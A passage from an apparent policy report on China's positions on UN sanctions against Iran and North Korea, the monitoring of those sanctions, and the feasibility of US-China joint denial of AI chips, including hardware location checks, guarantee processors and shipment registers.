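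China and Russia then proposed to extend Resolution 2231 for six months, until 18 April 2026. China's delegate said the draft would gain time for diplomacy and did not take sides. It failed on 26 September by the same 4 votes to 9, with the same 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia voted against it along with the Western members. Sierra Leone's delegate objected that the draft contained no dated steps to restore inspectors' access or lower enrichment. Denmark's delegate objected that it did not call for full cooperation with the IAEA.

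China deserves some credit for this draft. China held that the European notice was void, so in its view Iran would have been free of the old sanctions for good on 18 October, and extending the resolution would have kept Iran under the Council's scrutiny for another six months. Either China was willing to accept this for the sake of negotiations, or it expected most other countries to treat the sanctions as restored whatever it argued.

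The 30 days ran out on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in Europe. The UN Secretariat dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September, while Britain dates it to 28 September.

### The two legal cases

Britain's delegate told the Council that the resolution required only a notification, which the Europeans had sent. France's delegate cited IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal. In the European view, the sanctions returned because the Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

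China, Russia and Iran answer that the Council annexed the text of the nuclear deal to the resolution, and that governments therefore have to read the two together. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* sets out the deal's own procedure for disputes. A complaint goes first to a commission of the participants, then to their foreign ministers, then to an advisory board, for 15 days each. The commission has five more days to consider the board's opinion. An unresolved complaint can go to the Security Council as grounds for snapback only after these steps. The Europeans had invoked this procedure in 2020, but the commission never met to consider the complaint.

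Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, also points out that the Europeans were inconsistent. When Iran reduced its compliance after the American withdrawal, they rejected its justification because Iran had not exhausted the same procedure.

If each step took its full time, the procedure would last 50 days, and the Council's 30 days would bring the total to 80. The Europeans gave notice in late August 2025, only 51 days before the expiry date. To complete every step, they would have had to start by 30 July. They had little excuse for starting late, since they had known the expiry date for ten years. But paragraph 37 of the deal only calls for the complaining state to describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the procedure, and doesn't oblige it to complete every step. The Europeans can cite their 2020 complaint and the years of talks that followed. China can reply that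 the complaint never reached a meeting and so was not much of an effort.

China and its partners also invoke the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights from it. They complain that the Europeans failed to deliver the trade and finance promised to Iran, and kept their own sanctions, which they were due to lift in October 2023. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims on this ground at an early stage, and has generally been wary of the doctrine. Sedehi thinks the complaint would be stronger as an appeal to reciprocity and good faith. Either argument also counts against Iran, which had exceeded the deal's limits for six years and wanted to keep the benefits.

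Iran bases its charge of bad faith largely on the Cairo agreement, which it signed twelve days after the Europeans gave notice. Iran's foreign minister also told the Council that he had reached an understanding with his French counterpart and that American pressure had undone it. France's delegate said instead that Iran had refused to take concrete steps in the talks. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

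China's argument is much weaker when it complains, as its delegate did in June 2026, that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on snapback. Global Sanctions' *UN Security Council debates UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) notes that the procedure does not require consensus, and the drafters designed it that way. Arguing that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October does not help either, because the resolution would have ended the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue on that date only if nobody had validly triggered snapback first.

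The Europeans have the better case on the wording of the resolution. China's complaint about the skipped procedure is serious enough that a court might want to hear it, but no court is likely to. The International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion if the General Assembly or the Security Council asked for one, but it would not be binding.

The dispute matters for joint denial because China voted in 2015 for a clause that let other states restore sanctions over its objection, then rejected the result when they used it. China therefore prefers the Security Council partly because it has a veto there. But the United States also voted for Resolution 2231, and it abandoned the deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Beijing would remember that too if it were considering a new agreement with an automatic penalty.

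### The Council in 2026

In 2026 the disagreement spread from the sanctions to the Security Council's routine business. Most members believed snapback had revived the Iran sanctions committee, named after Resolution 1737, along with its duty to report every 90 days. China and Russia denied that the committee existed.

| Date | What others tried to do | What China did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | The United States, as the Council's president for the month, drafted a report on the committee's work | Blocked the report and the Council's monthly programme |
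| April | The United States asked to update the sanctions list; the Secretariat proposed experts for a new panel | Opposed both |
| 10 June | The IAEA's board told Iran to account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors | Voted against, with Russia and Niger |
| March, June, July and September | Council members met to discuss the sanctions or Resolution 2231 | Voted against holding each meeting |

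Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the events of March and April. China could not stop the meetings because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and it lost each vote 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Pakistan and Somalia abstained in March, June and July. In both votes of September 2025, Pakistan had sided with China and Somalia had opposed it. China's side shrank from four votes to two because Pakistan now abstained and Algeria, which had also sided with China in September, had left the Council.

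The committee's only remaining business was releasing frozen assets. Up to 10 March it received nine requests to do so, and approved them because no member objected in time. Each time, China and Russia wrote to the committee that they did not recognise it or consider themselves bound by the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The committee could not add names to the list, because one objection was enough to block an addition. Sedehi expects many other states to cite the dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions at all.

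The dispute over Iran also disrupted sanctions that had nothing to do with Iran. The Council's members must agree on who leads all its committees, and China and Russia would not accept a chair for the Iran committee, which they considered defunct. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that by August the Council had gone eight months without agreed leaders for any of its committees, the longest delay in its history. Successive monthly presidents had to act as caretakers. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, thought Russia was retaliating for snapback "with implicit support from China". Russia's envoy countered that the West was refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions, including those on North Korea.

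China's vote at the IAEA in June is harder to justify than its procedural objections. The agency could not verify the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, and it did not need Security Council sanctions to ask about it, because Iran had accepted inspections as a member of the NPT. China may have objected to the American role in the resolution, since American bombing had damaged some of the sites, but it had voted in 2006 to report Iran to the Council. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to refer Iran to the Council again, for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The next day China and Russia opposed a Council meeting on the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*), and a week later they vetoed the renewal of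 the panel that was meant to monitor the sanctions.

China still says it opposes an Iranian bomb. China Daily's *UN Security Council remains divided over reimposition of sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that at the September meeting Sun Lei called for Iran's nuclear work to proceed under "rigorous" IAEA safeguards and for "preventing any risk of nuclear proliferation". Sun also said the agenda item on Iran "has already been terminated". China can share the American goal and still refuse the sanctions, so someone who reads only its statements about the goal would overestimate how much the two governments agree.

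A settlement between Washington and Tehran could make the legal dispute irrelevant. Security Council Report's July briefing, *Iran* (2026), reports that under the two governments' memorandum of 17 June, the Security Council would endorse a final nuclear agreement. The United States would then need China at least not to veto the endorsement. But the ceasefire collapsed in July, and the 60 days set aside for negotiations ended in August without a final agreement.

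### Whether China still wants North Korea to disarm

The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, and no government claims they have lapsed. China voted for resolutions demanding that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons and remains bound by them, but it has become less clear whether China still wants that outcome.

For years China routinely named denuclearisation as a goal. In September 2005 it hosted the talks at which all six parties, including North Korea, agreed to aim for the "verifiable denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". A Chinese white paper on Asia-Pacific security in January 2017 committed the country to denuclearisation, peace and stability, and a settlement through dialogue. Geng Shuang still named denuclearisation as a goal in March 2024. China's official account of Xi Jinping's meeting with Kim Jong Un in September 2025 left it out, unlike the accounts of their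 meetings in 2018 and 2019, and so did the arms control white paper that November.

A single omission might be an editing choice, but one would expect a long policy paper on arms control to mention the goal of denuclearization. North Korea also gave China a reason to drop it. In 2022 it passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible, and in 2023 it wrote its nuclear policy into the constitution. If Chinese officials repeated the goal, they would be telling Kim to give up nuclear weapons he had publicly said he would keep.

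The summits of 2026 gave China chances to state a goal for particular countries. After the September meeting in Washington, it joined the United States in saying that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. This was easy for Beijing to say, since Iran says it does not want them. Saying the same about North Korea would contradict Kim's stated policy. The declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin released in Shenzhen in November refers only to preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons. That goal does not have to include removing the ones North Korea already has, and could be met by stopping it from selling them or stopping South Korea and Japan from building their own.

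China has not formally accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, and could still support a ban on selling the country missile parts or AI chips. Two suppliers can deny a technology to the same state for different reasons, but they would find it harder to agree on when to stop. If the United States wanted to lift the ban only after North Korea disarmed, and China wanted to lift it once the peninsula was calm, they would disagree after a few years without a nuclear test. Something like this happened after 2018, when China began to call for sanctions relief because North Korea had paused its tests.

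### Supplier clubs and the right to technology

Governments have also coordinated export controls outside the UN, in small groups of supplier countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers reactors and enrichment equipment, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some electronics. Members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each government decides which exports to license. China joined the nuclear group in 2004 but is not a member of the other three, and the missile group turned down its application.

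Joint denial of AI chips would probably begin as such a club, and China has campaigned against these clubs. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies. It urges governments to promote trade in materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The resolution is a recommendation and does not oblige any state to export anything.

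China's argument has a basis in the NPT, whose members gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Developing countries had no say in the supplier clubs' lists. The resolution preserves existing nonproliferation duties, so China could support it and still refuse to sell missile parts to North Korea. But China's own conduct fits the argument poorly. When it restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, it alone decided which foreign buyers would get the metals, including buyers in countries that had no part in its dispute with Washington.

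In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The organisation offers developing countries a share in AI as an alternative to depending on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council on 23 September that governments must not let safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as a veiled criticism of American controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

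A joint ban would therefore create a political problem for China but not for the United States, because China would be withholding chips alongside the government that its new partners accuse of withholding technology from them. China might accept this for a short list of targets that few developing countries would defend. A longer list, or one that the United States could extend by itself, would undercut China's promises to the other members.

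### Where the two lists overlap

The next table compares how the two governments and the Security Council treat the likeliest candidates.

| Possible target | United States | China | UN Security Council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Terrorist groups | Terrorist groups | Sanctions in force |
| North Korea | Rogue regime | Treaty ally; accepts existing sanctions but vetoed more in 2022 | Sanctions in force since 2006 |
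| Iran | Rogue regime | Partner; considers UN sanctions over | Disputed since September 2025 |
| Russia | Broad export controls since 2022 | Partner; rejects those controls | None; Russia has a veto |
| Pakistan | Penalties on its missile programme | Close partner and arms supplier | None on the state |
| China | Controls on advanced AI chips since 2022 | Wants the controls loosened | None; China has a veto |

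The first row is the easiest to agree on. China and the United States both sit on the committee that lists members of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and neither has an ally to protect in those organisations. Criminals who want AI for fraud or hacking are another plausible common target, because they rob people in both countries.

China and the United States disagree about other names. China delayed the UN listing of Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani militant group that attacks India, for about a decade, until 2019. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists, and China protested. The United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but China does not. Since 2019 the United States has also listed the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A promise to keep chips from "terrorists" could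 therefore require China to refuse sales to Iran's military, unless the two governments agreed on names beforehand. The Security Council's existing list of individuals and groups would be the obvious place to start.

North Korea is the only state in the table that both governments agree is under UN sanctions. On Iran, they would first have to settle or ignore the snapback dispute, and a chip agreement that relied on the UN list would be disputed from the start. A separate list for chips could avoid that dispute, but China would then be choosing to deny a partner something it believes no binding rule forbids it to supply, as it did with nuclear technology in 1997, when it wanted American reactors in return.

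China probably won't help the United States to isolate Russia, because it relies on Russian support in the Security Council. Pakistan would be a difficult case for both governments. In December 2024 the United States penalised the state agency that runs Pakistan's ballistic missile programme, and it has repeatedly penalised Chinese companies that supplied the programme. China sells Pakistan weapons and has built nuclear reactors there. But in 2026 Pakistan also tried to bring American and Iranian negotiators together, which gave the United States its own reason not to isolate it.

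China is one of the countries that the United States tries to keep from getting the best AI chips. No earlier partner in nuclear nonproliferation was in quite this position. The Soviet Union had its own bombs and uranium when it agreed to help keep them from others, and it did not need American supplies. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. Beijing could reasonably ask why it should police chips for a government that won't let China buy them. Any agreement would probably have to specify which chips Chinese companies could buy.

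At the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026, China, Russia and the United States were able to agree on non-proliferation in general terms. Their four-point declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but sets no date for it and mentions neither Iran nor North Korea. It also commits the three, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reforming the UN, but leaves open what they would change about sanctions or the veto.

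Such a dialogue could be useful, as the regular American and Soviet meetings on the subject were. But according to ABC News, the example of cooperation Trump gave in Shenzhen was the war against Iran. China condemns that war and considers Iran's nuclear file closed.

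## Whether Beijing accepts outside checks

If the dialogue that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen ever led to an agreement on chips, American officials would need a way to check whether China was complying. For 15 years UN investigators examined how well China and other countries enforced the sanctions on North Korea, and China often obstructed them. Yet China lets international inspectors into its chemical factories and has let American officials visit Chinese companies that buy sensitive American goods.

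### How the North Korea panel investigated

According to the Arms Control Association, the UN secretary-general appointed the eight members of the Panel of Experts. By custom, each permanent member of the Security Council had a national on the panel. UN contracts required all eight to be impartial, although some were on loan from their governments.

Eric Penton-Voak, who coordinated the panel from 2021 to 2023, describes its methods in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024). Many investigations began with intelligence that a government had edited to protect its sources. The panel looked for independent confirmation and wrote to the countries and companies involved. Before it named anyone in a report, it gave them a chance to explain themselves.

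The UN panel's investigations could reveal a good deal about China without a visit there. In *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, Wit (2024) interviewed Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019. She uncovered a network of North Korean agents that had made hundreds of thousands of transactions through Chinese banks. A single agent with one Chinese account could do the work of an entire North Korean bank. UN resolutions require governments to expel such agents, but Kleine-Ahlbrandt often found it difficult to persuade governments to do so.

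The panel could not compel states to answer its letters, and an unhelpful reply broke no binding rule, because Resolution 1874 only "urges" states to cooperate with the panel and supply information. China's replies were often narrow, as when it said it had no record of port calls by a coal ship that the panel had photographs of. Others were very general. In July 2023, after several governments wrote to China about tankers whose movements the panel had observed, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman answered that China had "always earnestly fulfilled its international obligations", Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. China could have provided a port log or an inspection report, which would have been a better answer.

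Other countries responded this way too. Penton-Voak says that in two years no sanctions evader, and no state that helped one, gave the panel a constructive reply. The panel also repeatedly asked China and Russia for their own information, partly to answer the complaint that it relied on Western sources, but neither provided any.

### China's member and the disputes over publication

The experts had to agree on a report's text, and then the members of the Security Council had to agree to publish it. China could stop a report at either stage.

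China has held up reports by the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel's Chinese expert has refused to sign one. China's reluctance delayed the release of the 2010 report by six months, according to Security Council Report (2011). The next year the Chinese expert refused to sign a report which found that North Korea and Iran had exchanged banned missile technology through a third country, which diplomats said was China. The report leaked almost immediately, and China's foreign ministry said it did "not represent the Security Council's position", DefenceTalk reported. China also blocked a report that its own expert, Xue Xiaodong, had signed, according to diplomats quoted by Dawn. Xue had evidently accepted findings that the Chinese government did not want published.

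China was not always obstructive. Arms Control Wonk's *China and the POE DPRK Report* (2012) records that China did not delay the release of the 2012 report.

Kleine-Ahlbrandt thinks the panel lost much of its independence around 2019. By this account, the United States first tried to hire someone who had represented it on the sanctions committee. China then went further by replacing its expert, who had come from a part of the government that did not answer to the foreign ministry, with an official who reported directly to the ministry. Other countries followed.

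Penton-Voak told a Korean newspaper in August 2023 that the Chinese and Russian members tried to keep out anything that "would not be acceptable" in their capitals, according to Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*. Governments became less willing to share good intelligence with the panel because these two members objected to using it. Penton-Voak may have had a grievance. George Lopez, another former member, says in USIP's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* that in 2023 China would let the panel continue only if its British coordinator, who must be Penton-Voak, was replaced. But Kleine-Ahlbrandt, who left four years earlier, also describes growing political pressure and shorter reports, with some of the best material moved to the annexes.

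The panel's reports included some material that embarrassed Beijing, such as photographs of North Korean coal ships off Chinese ports, even though the Chinese member could object. Banks and insurers used the names and account details in the reports to cut off smugglers. But according to Penton-Voak, the sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's recommendations about enforcement since 2017.

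The United States also used the committee's rules to bargain. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says it held up exemptions for aid groups in retaliation for Chinese and Russian delays in adding names to the sanctions list.

### Russia's veto and China's abstention

The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and for 14 years it did so unanimously. In the talks of early 2024, China asked to drop the panel's midterm report, to have the sanctions committee brief the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, and to have the committee endorse each of the panel's reports before the Council received it, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

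The last of these would have mattered most, because it would have let China or any other committee member keep a report even from the Council. The United States refused it but accepted the 120-day cycle. It also offered to keep the midterm report confidential and to have the Council consider reviewing the sanctions by April 2025. Russia held to its proposal for yearly renewal of the sanctions.

On 28 March 2024, thirteen Security Council members voted to renew the panel, Russia vetoed the draft and China abstained. Russia's delegate said the panel had become a weapon of the West, published biased information and analysed poor-quality photographs, according to the UN account of the meeting. The American delegate said Russia vetoed the draft because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own breaches. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being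 caught in the act.

China's delegate said little about the panel. He argued that sanctions should not be "set in stone" and supported Russia's call for an annual review. When asked the next day why China had abstained, a foreign ministry spokesman said that an "open showdown" in the Council did not help its authority, Zawya reported.

China's abstention meant it was formally willing to let the panel continue. Chang argues that China didn't need to veto because Russia was ready to. Many diplomats expected the Russian veto, so the abstention doesn't show what China would have done alone. The amendments China proposed are better evidence, and they would have preserved the panel while giving Beijing control over what the panel could tell others.

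### Eleven governments outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team has published three reports, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, on its hackers and IT workers, and on the other workers it sends abroad.

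MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), combines information from the member governments with public sources. The team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything it takes from the media. Before publishing, it told 35 governments about North Korean workers in their countries, and it printed replies that contained substantial new information.

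The report estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Koreans work in China. It also finds that 10,000 to 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The arrivals are stronger evidence against China's compliance than the total. Workers who stayed after the 2019 deadline might have been stuck when North Korea closed its border, but new workers can enter only if China lets them in.

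The high estimate for China is 3.5 times the low one. For Russia, the team estimates 15,000 to 30,000 workers, so the high figure is only twice the low one. If Beijing released its visa and residence records, they could narrow the range for China a great deal.

| | UN panel | MSMT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators | Eight experts, one of them Chinese | Eleven governments, all close partners of the United States |
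| Intelligence | Edited material, which governments shared less and less | The members' own material, with no Chinese or Russian veto over its use |
| Questions to China | Sent with the Council's backing, seldom answered usefully | Sent without the Council's backing |
| Publication | Needed the consent of Chinese experts and diplomats | Needs only the consent of its members |
| Findings against Western interests | Published some | Has no outside member to insist on them |

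The last row matters to governments that have to decide whether to believe the reports. In 2017 the panel revealed that Swift, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, was still serving North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions. Kleine-Ahlbrandt says the finding dismayed Western governments, but the publicity made Swift stop. A team made up of America's partners would have had less reason to publish the finding.

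North Korea calls the MSMT unlawful. Its foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, cited Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bans intervention in countries' domestic affairs, according to JURIST's *North Korea condemns formation of US-led sanctions monitoring team* (2024). The argument is weak because the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and governments don't need UN permission to publish what they know.

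The lack of UN authority is a more serious objection. Crisis Group points out that the sanctions committee can still gather evidence, but Russia and China may dismiss outsiders' submissions as biased. Chang reports that China opposed proposals for alternatives to the panel. Former panel members disagree about how much the lack of UN authority matters. Kleine-Ahlbrandt thinks a body outside the UN would lack credibility and influence, while Penton-Voak thinks independent monitoring had become impossible within the UN.

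Some governments have acted on the MSMT's findings anyway. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes how Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation, and how Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger. The MSMT also credits Laos and Vietnam with taking action. Pakistan, Laos and Vietnam all have close ties with China, so even governments that are not aligned with the United States can find the reports useful.

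The eleven governments still want the Security Council to restore the UN panel with its old strength and structure, according to their September 2026 statement, which Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026) reproduces. On 28 October, they and the European Union issued another statement supporting new American, Australian and EU sanctions on North Korea's workers, hackers and dealings with Russia. They also called on all UN members, "especially permanent members of the Security Council", to implement the resolutions fully, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026). Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that North Korea called the new sanctions futile.

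### The veto on the Iran panel

In 2010 China voted for Resolution 1929, which created a similar panel for Iran. The panel stopped work when the nuclear deal took effect. Western governments believe snapback revived it, and by March 2026 the UN Secretariat was choosing new experts. In June Russia's delegate promised to keep resisting any attempt to revive it, according to UN Transcripts.

The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On 17 September, China and Russia vetoed an American draft to extend it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained. China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's permanent representative, repeated that the Iranian nuclear issue was closed and said the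 draft would damage the Council's unity and hinder diplomacy.

A government that thinks the sanctions have ended will not vote to have breaches of them investigated. The veto is therefore weaker evidence about China's attitude to outside checks than the demands it made in 2024, when it accepted that the sanctions on North Korea were in force.

China supports IAEA inspections inside Iran, as its delegate said in June 2026 (Capital FM, 2026). IAEA inspectors would look at Iran's uranium, whereas the panel would also have looked at who was supplying Iran, including Chinese companies.

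### Chinese jets and the sanctions patrols

Several American allies send ships and aircraft to the seas around China to look for North Korean smuggling. Chang lists three encounters with Chinese forces. In October 2023, a Chinese jet flew dangerously close to a Canadian patrol plane over the East China Sea. In May 2024, a Chinese fighter fired flares in front of an Australian helicopter over the Yellow Sea. In June 2024, two fighters circled a Dutch frigate, and aircraft approached its helicopter. Chang says such intercepts have been common since 2018.

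Beijing says it was defending itself. It accused the Canadian plane of entering the airspace of Chiwei Yu, an islet that Japan administers and China claims, and said the Australian helicopter had deliberately flown close to Chinese airspace. Its defence ministry accused the Dutch of "flaunting military strength" in China's territorial sea and airspace, and of falsely claiming to be carrying out a UN mission.

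The Dutch said they were in international airspace. The claim of a UN mission is disputable, because the resolutions ask states to inspect suspicious ships with the flag state's consent but do not set up patrols. But the patrols do not need a UN mandate. Most governments hold that the law of the sea allows foreign military aircraft to fly beyond a country's territorial waters. China claims some control over military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

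Chang concludes that the Chinese military is protecting smugglers, but its main purpose is probably to keep foreign military aircraft away from China, whatever their mission. Chinese jets have also released flares close to Australian planes over the South China Sea, far from any North Korean coal ship. The intercepts still make smuggling harder to observe, and China could reduce the need for patrols by policing the waters where smuggling occurs and publishing the results.

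### Inspections that China allows

Inspectors from an international organisation have visited China some 700 times under the chemical weapons treaty, going to sites that China has declared. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but no member has ever requested one. China's cooperation at undeclared sites is therefore untested.

The NPT does not require China to accept IAEA safeguards, because the treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. China has volunteered a list of civilian plants for inspection, and the agency inspects a few of them. It also used to report its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year, but it has not done so since 2017.

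Both arrangements also cover some Chinese exports, which makes them more relevant to joint denial. Under a protocol in force since 2002, China reports certain nuclear exports bound for countries without nuclear weapons. Members of the chemical weapons treaty report their yearly trade in listed chemicals, and the treaty's secretariat compares exporters' figures with importers'. China has accepted these duties for two decades or more. Every member with a chemical industry has to file the chemical reports, which go to an agency that treats much of the information as confidential. The North Korea panel, by contrast, published the names of Chinese companies and accused them of helping North Korea.

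American visits to Chinese companies have neither of these advantages for Beijing. Under a 2004 understanding, US Commerce Department officials may check that US exports are where the Chinese buyer said they would be. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. For about two years up to 2022, it arranged almost none, partly because of the pandemic.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department said it would put a company on a list of buyers it could not verify if a government held up a check on the company for 60 days. After another 60 days, the department would begin moving the company to a stricter blacklist. Visits resumed, and in December the department took about two dozen Chinese companies off the first list. Beijing allowed the checks when refusing them would have cut its companies off from American supplies. That pressure works on a Chinese company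 that wants to buy American chips, but has much less effect on one that sells Chinese chips.

### Location checks

Checks built into the chips might depend less on Beijing's consent. The simplest uses signal delays, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A server in a known place sends a random number to a chip, and the chip signs it with a secret key that its maker has stored inside. The server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time *t* puts a limit on the chip's distance *d*, where *c* is the speed of light:

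*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Suppose that chips licensed for Singapore must answer a server there within 10 milliseconds, which is only possible from within 1,500 kilometres. Pyongyang is about 4,700 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 31 milliseconds and the chip would fail the test.

The method is much less useful on China's border with North Korea. Pyongyang is only about 170 kilometres from Dandong, which adds little more than a millisecond to the reply, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. The North Korean city of Sinuiju is just across the river from Dandong. More precise checks would need servers in north-eastern China, which only Beijing could permit. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline, so the chip would have to stop working if it missed its checks.

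A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The MSMT estimates that more than a thousand North Korean programmers already live in China. They could use processors in a Chinese data centre without moving the hardware, and the data centre would have to check its customers to catch them.

American law could require Nvidia to add location checks to its chips even if Beijing objected, but Chinese buyers might then avoid the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American proposals to track advanced chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying it.

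### Guarantees that neither side controls

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a second, smaller processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This "guarantee processor" could prove how the chip is used and stop it from breaking agreed rules. The paper mentions long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, which would give China reason to distrust an American design.

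The paper proposes using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. Each processor would guard against a backdoor in the other. Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protects the comparison, which might mean nesting one side's casing inside the other's. The paper suggests that duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

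The factories would also need monitoring. The paper proposes cameras, on-site representatives of each bloc, and detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped *n* compromised devices into production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices but only about 10 per cent for 100. The tests would therefore be more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a small favour to a friendly government.

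These tests would miss chips made before the rules and chips from a secret production line that left out the guarantee processor. The paper proposes relying on registers and national intelligence agencies to find both kinds. Designing and testing the hardware would also take years of cooperation between governments that do not trust each other, so this approach needs much goodwill from Beijing at the start, though less later.

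### A shared register of shipments

A register like the one in Belfield's plan would need no new hardware. The seller and buyer could separately report every transfer, much as exporters and importers of listed chemicals do now. A shipment that appeared in only one report would prompt an inquiry. Both governments would have to agree on what to count and in which units, to avoid repeating the dispute over barrels and tonnes.

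Two companies working together could still file matching false reports, so the register would also need Belfield's random audits. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them. Inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If smugglers had taken only 100, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. A modest number of visits could therefore catch large diversions, provided the inspectors chose the chips themselves and arrived before anyone could replace them. China, however, has usually insisted on arranging foreign visits itself.

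### Chips made in China

All three methods are hardest to apply to chips that Chinese companies design and make, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, which SMIC manufactures in mainland China. The United States can legally require Nvidia to build features into its products, but only Beijing has that power over Huawei. If Huawei added a location check, it would hold the secret keys and could issue a second set to chips it wanted to hide. A register would be based on production figures that outsiders could not confirm without access to the factories.

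SMIC would have a strong reason to refuse that access. The United States restricts SMIC's purchases of advanced manufacturing equipment, and inspectors counting chips would also see which foreign machines it had obtained. Their report could lead to new American sanctions. Beijing would probably want either a promise from Washington not to use the inspections this way or inspectors from an international agency with strict confidentiality rules.

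Investigators without access to the factories could still examine chips found in a target state. The UN panel examined debris from a North Korean rocket that South Korea had recovered from the sea, and traced some of the foreign parts to their makers. A serial number on an Ascend chip found in North Korea might show when Huawei made it, but investigators would have to ask Huawei or the Chinese government who had bought it.

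## What the record says about AI chips

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have reported finding a Huawei Ascend chip in Iran or North Korea. The most direct evidence is an allegation against SMIC, which makes Ascend chips, but it concerns factory equipment rather than finished chips.

### The allegation against SMIC

On 26 March 2026, four weeks into the war on Iran, two senior Trump administration officials told Reuters that SMIC had sent chipmaking tools to Iran's military. *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 2026) reported that the shipments had begun about a year earlier. The officials had "no reason to believe that any of this has stopped", and one thought SMIC had almost certainly also trained Iranians in its technology. One said Iran could use the tools for any electronics that need chips.

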